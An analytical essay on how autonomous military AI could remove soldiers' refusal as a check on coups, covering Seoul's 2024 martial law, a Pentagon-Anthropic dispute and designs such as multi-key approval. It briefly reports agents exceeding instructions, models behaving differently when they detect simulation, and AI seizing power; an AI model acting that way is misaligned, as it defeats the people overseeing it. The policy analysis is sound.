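### From Hume's guards to robot soldiers

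The philosopher David Hume made the classic argument about this dependence in his 1741 essay "Of the First Principles of Government". He was surprised by how easily a few people govern many. The governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their rulers, who therefore have only opinion to support them. Hume thought this was true even of military despotisms. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks or praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

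Hume's "opinion" covers more than conscience, since it includes both the belief that a ruler has a right to govern and the belief that one benefits from his rule. A guard who obeys because the pay is good is still led by opinion, and a rival can offer him more. The argument therefore shows that a ruler has to keep his guards willing, but not that their willingness protects anyone else.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt took up the same line of thought in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), which separates power from violence. Power, in her sense, comes from people acting together and depends on their numbers, while violence depends on implements and can, up to a point, be carried out by a few people. A government has far better weapons than its citizens, but only for as long as soldiers and police are prepared to use them. During the Hungarian revolution, she notes, arms changed hands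 within hours. When protests shook France in 1968, President de Gaulle could not rely on commands alone. He had to leave Paris at night to see General Massu and other commanders, and in her account he won their support with concessions.

Hannah Arendt wrote that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this. They would remove the human factor completely and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes the passage from *On Violence* (1970), the book that grew out of the essay.

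Arendt was describing an extreme case, and no existing army comes close to it. Her essay also repeats a forecast that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years, which was badly wrong. She did not think the man with the button would have power in her sense of the word. A gun can produce instant obedience, but not the willing cooperation a country needs to function. That would limit what he could build, but it would not protect his victims. Arendt thought that if Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, his campaign would have ended in massacre and submission.

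"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) applies the argument to current AI. Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, begins his interview with Davidson by asking how people stage coups without AI. A traditional plotter has to find soldiers who will follow him. If machines can do the work of soldiers, planners and clerks, he only has to win over the people who control the machines. A small group might then manage what used to require part of an army.

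### Ten bridges to a parliament

The size of this advantage depends on how likely the soldiers were to refuse. Suppose the parliament stands on an island with ten bridges, and the general orders one company to seal each of them. He needs at least eight to comply, because with three bridges open enough legislators could get across to hold a vote. Each company commander has a 0.3 probability of refusing, and each decides alone. The probability that the general succeeds is:

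P(8 or more comply) = 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

The three terms are the chances that exactly eight, nine and ten commanders obey, and 45 is the number of ways to pick the two who refuse. The general fails more often than he succeeds, even though each commander is more likely than not to obey.

Now suppose one decision governs all ten companies, as it might if they were machines and a single officer had to load their configuration. If that officer also refuses with probability 0.3, the general succeeds 70% of the time. If neither the officer nor the machines can refuse, nothing at this step stops him. The table repeats the calculation for more obedient and less obedient officers.

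| How the companies decide | Refusal probability 5% | Refusal probability 30% | Refusal probability 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent decisions | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| One shared decision | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| No capacity to refuse | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With obedient officers, the general has little to gain from machines. He even does slightly worse with one shared decision than with ten separate ones, because he can still succeed if he loses two bridges, but one refusal of the shared decision would lose him all ten. The two arrangements are equally good for him when the probability of refusal is about 13%. Above that, he does better if one person decides.

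The least realistic assumption here is that officers decide independently. Company commanders listen to the same radio and telephone one another, so their refusals, like their errors of judgment, are correlated. Suppose that on half of such nights the mood in the army favours the general and each officer refuses with probability 0.1, while on the other half it is against him and the probability is 0.5. The average is still 0.3, but the general now succeeds 93% of the time when the mood favours him and 5% when it does not, or about 49% overall. Real officers therefore probably fall somewhere between the first two rows of the table, and the gain from replacing them with machines is smaller than it would be if the ten officers decided independently.

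The example also assumes that the general does nothing to improve his odds. In practice he would pick companies he trusted, call the most loyal commander first so that the others heard that an officer had already agreed, and send spare troops. If he needed only six of the ten bridges, he would have an 85% chance of success even if the officers decided independently. The model treats refusal as a yes or no, which leaves out the officer who agrees and then stalls.

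### The soldiers in Seoul

That kind of half-compliance played a part in South Korea on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, the country's parliament. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* contains the court's findings on his orders and much of what followed.

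Soldiers and police carried out many of Yoon's orders. Troops landed on the Assembly's grounds by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. The national police chief, whom Yoon called six times, ordered a complete blockade. Other soldiers went to the election commission and controlled the entrances, took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system, all without a warrant.

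Yoon ordered army special forces, among others, to force the door at the Assembly and "pull out those inside", but the members stayed and voted to demand an end to martial law. Some members had climbed over fences to get past the police blockade, although others never got in. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes lawmakers forcing their way past soldiers to reach the vote.

The judges concluded that the Assembly was able to vote promptly because of citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. In the ruling they read out, they did not name the units that held back or distinguish deliberate refusal from hesitation. Telling the two apart can be difficult because an officer who stalls on purpose will try to look merely slow.

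A second court took a similar view in January 2026 when it convicted former prime minister Han Duck-soo. Asia Business Daily's *Martial Law Ended Thanks to the Unarmed People* reports that Judge Lee Jin-gwan credited three groups with ending martial law: the people who resisted, the politicians who got in and voted, and "some soldiers and police officers" who resisted illegal orders or took part only passively. Other accounts leave out the soldiers. *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (Delury, 2025), for example, attributes the outcome to citizen action, legislative resolve and judicial review.

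Neither court tried to measure how much each group contributed, which would be hard to do. Passive soldiers could not have ended martial law, because only the members could vote, but determined soldiers could probably have emptied the chamber before the vote. The crowd also contributed to the soldiers' reluctance, because an order that sets soldiers against ordinary citizens gives them a strong reason to hesitate, whereas an autonomous vehicle would stop for a crowd only if somebody had configured it to.

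The case also shows that a president has to involve many people in such a plan. Just before the declaration, Yoon briefly explained its purpose to the prime minister and nine other members of the State Council, his cabinet. The defence minister asked the head of military counterintelligence to find the Assembly's speaker and 14 party leaders for possible arrest. That commander asked the intelligence service to help, so with each request another official learned what was going on.

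Some of those officials have since been sentenced to prison for taking part. In February 2026, a court of first instance sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Korean Law Demystified!'s *Former President Yoon Suk-yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026) lists terms of 30 years for the former defence minister, 12 for the national police chief, ten for the Seoul police chief and three for the commander of the Assembly's guards. An officer who receives a similar order in future can take those sentences into account, but the threat of prison cannot deter an autonomous vehicle.

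### What defections do to governments

South Korea is only one case, and it is famous because martial law failed there. To find out whether soldiers' disloyalty generally matters, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2008) assembled data on all known major resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006, both violent and nonviolent. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, they argue that nonviolent campaigns are better at winning over a government's supporters and neutralising its security forces. Armed campaigns attract fewer active participants and give the government an excuse to hit back, so its soldiers have more reason to stay loyal.

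Chenoweth writes in openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* that defections by security forces "dramatically increase" a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. Her examples of defection include security forces in the Philippines' People Power campaign, Israeli soldiers who declined to serve in the occupied territories during the First Intifada, and transport workers during the California farm workers' movement. The powerful need cooperation from other people as well as soldiers, and some of those people will still have jobs in an army of machines.

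These findings do not prove that defections cause governments to fall. Many soldiers may change sides because they can see that the government is finished. A third factor, such as an economic collapse, can weaken both the government and its soldiers' loyalty. People may also choose peaceful protest in countries where they suspect that the army won't shoot, which would make nonviolence look more persuasive than it is. A list of major campaigns also tends to leave out protests that loyal troops crushed on the first day.

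Later work has narrowed the claim. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence that nonviolent campaigns increase defection "limited and mixed". They think one reason is that earlier studies lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. A soldier who faces unarmed crowds has the burden of repressing them, one who faces rebels has the burden of fighting, and either may find it hard to leave. When they separate the kinds of disloyalty, they find that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to set off large-scale shifts of loyalty but have no general effect across all kinds of disloyalty.

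Even so, the timing problem doesn't apply to every case. A soldier who joins the winning side at the last minute changes little, but if soldiers won't clear a square, the government has lost the use of them, whatever their motives. If machines could clear the square, protesters would have fewer people to win over, and most of those people would be too far away to hear them. This is an inference from how defection works, since nobody has data on a campaign against a largely autonomous force.

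### The major who refused to work on software

Some of the people out of the commander's earshot would be technicians, and they can refuse too. Florian Pfaff, a Bundeswehr major who worked on a military software project called SASPF, did so in 2003. As the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, he asked whether his work would support the war. According to DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance*, he had no guarantee that it would not, and he considered the war unconstitutional and a breach of international law. Germany had not joined the invasion, but it let American military aircraft fly over the country, and its soldiers guarded American bases in Germany, which freed American troops for Iraq.

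Major Pfaff's superiors responded much as they might have to a soldier who refused to fire. According to *HU macht Radio*, an account by the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group that supported him, he spent a week under psychiatric examination, which found nothing wrong with him. His superiors then ordered him to stop examining whether he was contributing to a crime. *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden* (Narr, 2006), a campaign brochure, records that Pfaff refused orders twice in April 2003. A military court demoted him to captain in February 2004, and he appealed.

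Baudisch's *Germany v. N* (2017) reports that the Federal Administrative Court acquitted a soldier of disobedience on 21 June 2005. Hebeler's *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten* describes the ruling as the first to hold that an order may not bind a soldier when carrying it out would violate his freedom of conscience. According to Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), internal defence ministry guidance for the Bundeswehr's legal advisers and law instructors aimed to minimise the effect of such refusals on military readiness while respecting freedom of conscience.

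The case matters for autonomous systems because Major Pfaff was nowhere near the fighting. He refused to help build something that others might use in a war he thought illegal. If machines replace the ten companies at the bridges, this is the kind of refusal that remains, and the people who can make it are those who write the software, load the configuration and maintain the vehicles.

A technician's refusal can stop far more than a captain's if nobody else can do the work, but it has to come earlier, when less is known about how the work will be used. The captain at a bridge can see legislators in front of him, while a programmer months before may see only a play called "secure crossing", which an army could use to protect a parliament as easily as to close it. Major Pfaff had an unusual amount of information, since the war was in the news every day and he objected to the whole of it. His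 acquittal protected only his own conscience and did not oblige the Bundeswehr to drop the software.

How much protection technicians provide depends on whether the general needs all of them or only one. Suppose three people can load the configuration, and each refuses independently with probability 0.3. If he needs all three to consent, he succeeds 34% of the time (0.7³), slightly less often than with ten independent captains. If any one of them can load it alone, he succeeds 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), because he can keep asking until somebody agrees.

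Large projects also divide the work so finely that nobody may recognise an order worth refusing. One team labels the images, another writes the route planner, and a third tests the radios. Arendt called bureaucracy "the rule by Nobody" and thought it the most tyrannical form of government, because there is no one left to answer for what it does.

### The case for soldiers who cannot refuse

An army whose soldiers always obey would not necessarily be more dangerous than existing armies. Soldiers have often obeyed criminal orders, including those of the Nazi regime, and the troops at the election commission in Seoul did what they were told. Arendt thought the human instinct to submit was at least as strong as the desire to rule, and perhaps more important politically. In the example of the bridges, if each officer has only a 5% chance of refusing, replacing them all with machines raises the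 general's chance of success from 99% to 100%. Refusal is a serious barrier only if refusal rates are much higher than that, at least for some orders.

Soldiers' willingness to refuse probably restrains a commander for some orders and not for others. Soldiers may find it easier to fire on foreigners than on their own neighbours, and easier to stand at a roadblock than to drag a legislator out of her seat. An order to overthrow a government in its own capital, in front of a crowd, is among the orders they are most likely to refuse. The same soldiers might provide little protection to civilians in an occupied country.

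The freedom to disobey also lets soldiers commit crimes that no commander ordered. People kill prisoners out of fear, revenge or boredom, and a machine has none of these motives. Ferguson (2025) names Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, as a leading proponent of the view that robots could behave "more ethically on the battlefield" than people do. Replacing soldiers with machines could save many lives if most atrocities begin with soldiers acting against their orders, but it would remove one of the few obstacles to atrocities if most begin with an order from above. The main source of atrocities surely differs from army to army, so an obedient machine force would be a much better idea under some governments than under others.

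Soldiers who can refuse orders may also mutiny against a democracy. Suppose an elected president orders ten companies to hold the bridges open against a general's coup and needs eight of them to comply. If each refuses with the same probability of 0.3, she also succeeds only 38% of the time. Coups generally need officers who disobey their lawful government, so a force that could not disobey would deprive plotters of recruits. Egypt's army abandoned President Hosni Mubarak during mass protests in 2011, then overthrew his elected successor two years later.

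This argument is sound as long as the lawful government controls the machines, which depends heavily on who can change their configuration. A general who wants to use human soldiers against the government has to persuade hundreds of them, but one with the access codes might take over the machines in an evening. And in South Korea the danger came from the president himself, the lawful commander-in-chief, so machines that reliably obeyed the head of state would have carried out his orders.

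Defenders of autonomous systems can also point out that a well-designed vehicle would log its orders, who gave them and what it did. Investigators in Seoul had to piece much of this together from people who had strong reasons to distort it. A complete log would make it harder for a commander to claim that he had only meant to give a warning, as Yoon did about his declaration of martial law. But records help mainly after a coup has failed. If it succeeds, the people whose actions were logged appoint the prosecutors and may be able to delete the logs.

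A commander with machines still needs other people. Vehicles need fuel, spare parts and mechanics, and the mechanics' wages have to come from a treasury or a bank. Clerks, power workers and lorry drivers could stop work. These dependencies make it hard to *rule* with machines alone, but most would take time to stop a commander. Sealing ten bridges takes one night, and the vehicles can do it on the fuel already in their tanks. By the time a strike empties the depots, the legislators may be in prison. The soldiers in Seoul were useful partly because they could hold back within minutes.

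Finally, the general has to trust his machines. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter objects that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems to seize power, because he would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. This objection rests on the large assumption that the AI has aims of its own, but ordinary unreliability would be enough to worry a plotter. Agents in recent security tests went beyond their instructions and treated automated replies as permission, so a model that runs all ten roadblocks might do something he never ordered at every bridge at once. He could hardly test the model in a public exercise. He could rehearse in simulation, but a model that detects the simulation may behave differently during the real coup.

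## Whether military systems should be able to refuse orders

An army that replaces soldiers with machines could try to give the machines some of the soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Here, a system refuses when it could carry out an order from someone entitled to command it but does not, because of what the order would do. The vehicles at the river would be refusing if the brigade commander told them to take the ford at once and they waited for the refugees to clear the road. In 2026, a dispute between the U.S. government and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised the question of who may put limits of any kind on a military system.

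### "Respect the chain of command"

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Under the update, the armed forces are to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

The memorandum defines the chain of command as the proper succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Read strictly, this means that a general who orders vehicles to seal a parliament is acting outside the chain of command, so vehicles that disobeyed him would still be complying with it. The White House requires systems to operate in accordance with the law, but it does not require them to judge whether an objective is lawful. It also requires them to be steerable, meaning that someone can "shape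 the internal behavior of a system" towards whatever objectives it is given, and this definition does not specify that the objectives must be lawful.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". On this view, people check whether an order is lawful and machines carry it out.

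The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. A vendor therefore could not keep a remote switch for stopping an operation it disliked. It is less clear whether the clause covers a refusal that the vendor trained into the model before delivery and disclosed to the government.

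If Major Nichols is right that "respect requires discretion", a system that respects the chain of command must be able to do something other than obey. Yet he also wants engineers to remove the refusals that vendors build into models, then train the models on the law of war. These positions are compatible if he objects only to vendors choosing what models refuse.

The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no updated directive seems to have appeared by early December. Work on the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command has moved faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes new internal guidance on setting up the command. In June, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the Pentagon could study the risks of friendly fire and civilian harm in 90 days, so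 the delay may not be a bad thing.

### The case against a company's veto

In a democracy, the armed forces are commanded by a government that voters elect and can remove if it gives bad orders. If a company trains its model to refuse certain orders, people whom voters did not elect and cannot remove have decided what the army may do. The company also writes its rules months in advance, usually without the classified information that a commander has. Because the same model may run in every vehicle, a mistaken refusal could stop many units at once.

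A company's values can also change. A new owner might care more about sales in a country that the army is about to fight. People who are pleased that a vendor's model would refuse to seal off a parliament might feel differently about a model that refused to defend an ally.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. Three days earlier, Defense Secretary Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Both statements appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted much of this principle, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

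The argument works best against refusals that the government cannot see, or that a vendor can add after delivery, because no commander can plan around them. It is weaker against a limit in a signed contract, because the government can buy from another company if it dislikes the limit, and the company can decline to sell if it dislikes a use. But that freedom shrinks if only a few companies make the best models. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the United States depends on a technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

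Nguyen also asks whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are lawful. He thinks Congress should. His co-author Michael Horowitz agrees with the White House that people should remain accountable for military AI, but he points out that this works only if those who enforce the rules respect checks and balances. The democratic argument against a company's veto therefore supports law made by elected representatives, but it does not show that a president's own reading of the law should be final.

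### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until March. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off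 from military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This objection would no longer apply if the models became good enough. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. Amodei also called for "bright red lines" against governments' abuse of AI within democracies in a January 2026 essay. The concern about abuse would grow as the models improved, because a more capable system would be more useful to someone who wanted to govern without people's consent.

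The argument from reliability also applies to refusing orders. If a model cannot be relied on to choose a target, it probably cannot be relied on to judge whether a general's order is lawful, because both decisions depend on recognising people, guessing their purposes and noticing when a situation is unusual. A mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken strike, except when a brigade under fire is waiting for support.

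No military system refused an order in this dispute. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The closest case to a machine's refusal in the California record was in 2025, when an ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

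### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two statutes to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged the exclusion in two courts. On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also found that the company did not fit the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's use of the second statute by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

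The majority in the second ruling concluded that Anthropic's way of training Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Pentagon had told the judges that lives might be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The majority did not require bad intent on Anthropic's part, though the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did.

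Under that reasoning, the Pentagon could treat almost any trained refusal as a security risk, even one that matched the law of war exactly. The same reasoning could also apply to models with no deliberate limits. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model of that kind. In an account critical of the ruling, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

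Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support, warning that the ruling would discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until the court decides, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts under the second statute, but not under the first.

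### Four designs

The lawsuits are about who may sell what to the Pentagon, so an engineer would still have to decide what a vehicle does when it receives a doubtful order. There are at least four ways to design that response, and an army could combine them.

| Design | What the system has to know | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey any authenticated order | Whose key signed the order | Outsiders, and officers with no authority over the system | The key's rightful holder gives a criminal order, or somebody steals the key |
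| Obey within fixed legal limits | What the order would do, and whether that breaks a listed rule | Clear crimes that are on the list | False information, disputed law, mistaken refusals |
| Pause and report to a second authority | That the order is doubtful, and whom to ask | A commander acting alone | No link, no time, or a second authority who is part of the plot |
| Require several officials to approve a change of configuration | Whose keys approved the current configuration | One person changing how the whole force behaves | Officials collude or cannot be reached, or the old configuration already permits the crime |

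Authentication is the simplest check a system can make before obeying an order. The commander's device signs each order with a secret digital key, and the vehicle checks the signature before acting. A valid signature shows that this key signed the order and that nobody has altered the order since, but not who was holding the device or why they sent it.

Suppose autonomous vehicles are designed to obey any authentic order. Refugees are on the road to a ford, but the brigade commander cannot see the road. When her communications link to the vehicles is restored, she orders them to cross immediately, and they drive at the refugees. A captain would have told her about the refugees, and she would probably have changed her mind. The vehicles could be built to report them too, but under this design they would not wait for her answer.

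Authentication stops a general from sending vehicles in the capital to the parliament if the general's key does not cover them. This protects an elected government, but it does not stop an order from the top of the chain of command. In Seoul, the order came from the president, whose key would have been valid.

### Machines that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. It focuses on agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, and so could also break the law as well as they could. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies this proposal to the state. It argues that a government must verify that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before it entrusts them with its power.

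*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically evaluates a proposal for law-following AI, which it summarizes as ranking compliance with the law above an agent's other design objectives. The agent would have legal duties without being a legal person with rights. How reliably it met those duties would depend on its training and testing.

The proposal answers much of the democratic complaint about companies, because a system that refuses an unlawful order is applying a limit that elected legislators chose. It also gives effect to the "lawful objective" in NSPM-11. A government that asks for "all lawful uses" gives up nothing it has claimed if its systems refuse unlawful ones, but it loses the final say, when an order is given, over which uses are unlawful.

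At the ford, a fixed legal limit would let the vehicles refuse an order to drive into people, if their cameras recognise them as people. An order to cross slowly behind the refugees is harder to judge, because it might draw shellfire onto them. Whether that order is lawful depends on proportionality, which a fixed rule cannot settle.

In the parliament case, the law is clearer but the facts are harder to establish. A vehicle may receive only the order "close bridge 4 to all traffic until 08:00", which is lawful before a marathon or during a bomb scare. To recognise the order as part of a coup, the software would need information that the legislature was about to vote, that its members were among the people being turned back, and that other vehicles were closing the other nine bridges. One way round this is a standing exception that requires vehicles closing a bridge to let legislators through.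 The vehicle would then only have to recognise a legislator, not infer the general's motives, though the general could still get round the exception by falsely reporting that legislators' passes had been forged.

### Objections to legal limits

Lawyers often disagree about what the law is. The two American courts had largely the same record and reached opposite results within a month, although under different statutes. In South Korea, the Constitutional Court ruled against President Yoon four months after he declared martial law. Software on the bridge that night would have had to decide in minutes whether the declaration was valid. If it deferred to any document with the president's signature, it would have helped Yoon, but if it ignored such documents, it might also ignore a lawful emergency order during an invasion.

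If unlawful orders are rare, even a system that seldom refuses lawful orders can be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the software refuses 95% of unlawful orders but also 1% of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it correctly refuses nine or ten and wrongly refuses about 1,000. More than 99% of its refusals are then mistakes, some of them in combat. Commanders would quickly demand an override, which a general planning a coup could also use.

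A much smaller share of refusals would be mistaken if the software could refuse only a short list of grave and unusual orders. Suppose the list covers placing armed vehicles around a parliament, and one such order in ten is unlawful. With the same error rates, 1,000 such orders would produce 95 correct refusals and nine mistaken ones. All these figures are invented, but the comparison supports keeping the list short. Rules about parliaments, courts and polling stations would almost never interfere with a battle, whereas a general instruction to refuse anything unlawful could do so at any time.

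People can also deceive the system. A general could tell his vehicles that there is a bomb on the island and that closing the bridges will save lives. Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would prevent foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. A system that can refuse orders gives an enemy another way to manipulate it, such as disguising soldiers as refugees so that the vehicles refuse to advance.

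If military systems can refuse orders, someone has to write the limits on what they will obey. If a company writes them, critics can again object that the people deciding are unelected. If the executive writes them, a president who wants to seal off the parliament can first remove the rule against it. A legislature has the best claim, since it makes the law and is the body that rule protects, but legislators write in general terms. The Senate's defence bill, as NOTUS describes it, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not explain what that judgment would involve. Engineers would have to turn the phrase into conditions a vehicle can test, and would make many of the decisions in doing so.

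O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI a "plausibly desirable" technology, which is a fair description for military use. A few clear prohibitions are worth building in, but nobody has shown that software can apply all of the law to orders given in war.

### Asking somebody else

A system that cannot judge an order may still be able to detect that it is unusual and check it with a second authority. This requires much less legal skill than refusing it. A vehicle ordered to close every route to a legislature would only have to match the order to a list of those it must report, without establishing that a coup is under way.

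At the ford, the second authority might be a duty officer or military lawyer at division headquarters. If the brigade commander's order to cross arrives at 04:40 and an answer takes 15 minutes, the brigade can still use the ford before 06:00. If every vehicle reports every doubt, the duty officer will have a queue by 05:00 and will start approving orders without reading them. If the link fails again after the order arrives, no answer will come, so the vehicles still need a fallback such as scouting.

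A second authority whom the general does not command must confirm any order to use the vehicles at the parliament. In Seoul, the defence minister was part of the plan, so his ministry would have promptly confirmed the order. The speaker of the legislature or a judge would be a better choice. Either might be asleep or under arrest, or the general might jam the link, so the vehicles must refuse the order if they receive no reply. At the front, the same rule would let an enemy block orders by jamming the link, so the default must depend on where the vehicles are and what the order is.

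Engineers also have to decide where a vehicle waits while it checks a doubtful order. If a general orders it to close a bridge and it drives onto the bridge before pausing, it has already done what he wanted. A vehicle that receives a doubtful order of this kind should therefore check before it leaves its depot, and pull back if the doubt arises later.

### Several keys

In the last design, the vehicles accept new objectives, weights or prohibitions in their configuration only if several officials have signed the change with their own keys. The vehicles can check the signatures without interpreting the change or detecting the bridge.

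Requiring several officials to approve any change to the weight on civilian casualties would do little for the refugees that night, because the weight was set before the vehicles left and nobody could assemble the officials at 04:30 to revise it. The requirement would stop the brigade commander from lowering the weight alone because she was in a hurry, but it would also stop her from raising it alone. A sensible rule would let a single commander make her vehicles more cautious but require several signatures to make them less cautious.

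The parliament's protection depends on how many signatures the general needs and whose they are. Suppose five officials hold signing keys. Each is available and willing to sign a lawful change 90% of the time. Each independently refuses to sign for the coup with a probability of 30% if they are officers the general works with, or 70% if they come from institutions he does not control.

| Signatures needed out of five | Lawful change goes through | Coup goes through, 30% refuse | Coup goes through, 70% refuse |
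|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 83% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 97% | 47% |
| 3 | 99% | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 92% | 53% | 3% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 0.2% |

When the general needs three signatures from his colleagues, he succeeds 84% of the time. Requiring all five would reduce that to 17%, but the army would lose about four in ten lawful changes. The army could achieve nearly the same reduction without losing any more lawful changes by keeping the requirement at three and choosing officials who are more independent. If the officials influence one another, as officers do, the real figures will be less favourable than those in the table.

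The general may not need a new configuration. If the vehicles already have a play called "secure crossing", he can call it ten times without any signatures. The army therefore needs a short list of orders, such as closing off a legislature, that require several signatures even when the configuration permits them. Changing the list must also require several signatures, because otherwise he could remove an order from the list before giving it.

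Under NSPM-11, a vendor could hardly be one of the required signatories, because it could then block changes to a system that troops depend on. Requiring a judge's or legislator's signature would avoid that problem, but a president could object that the signatory was taking over part of his command of the armed forces. The objection would be weaker if the requirement covered only orders against the country's own institutions, because the signatory would then have no say over ordinary battlefield orders.
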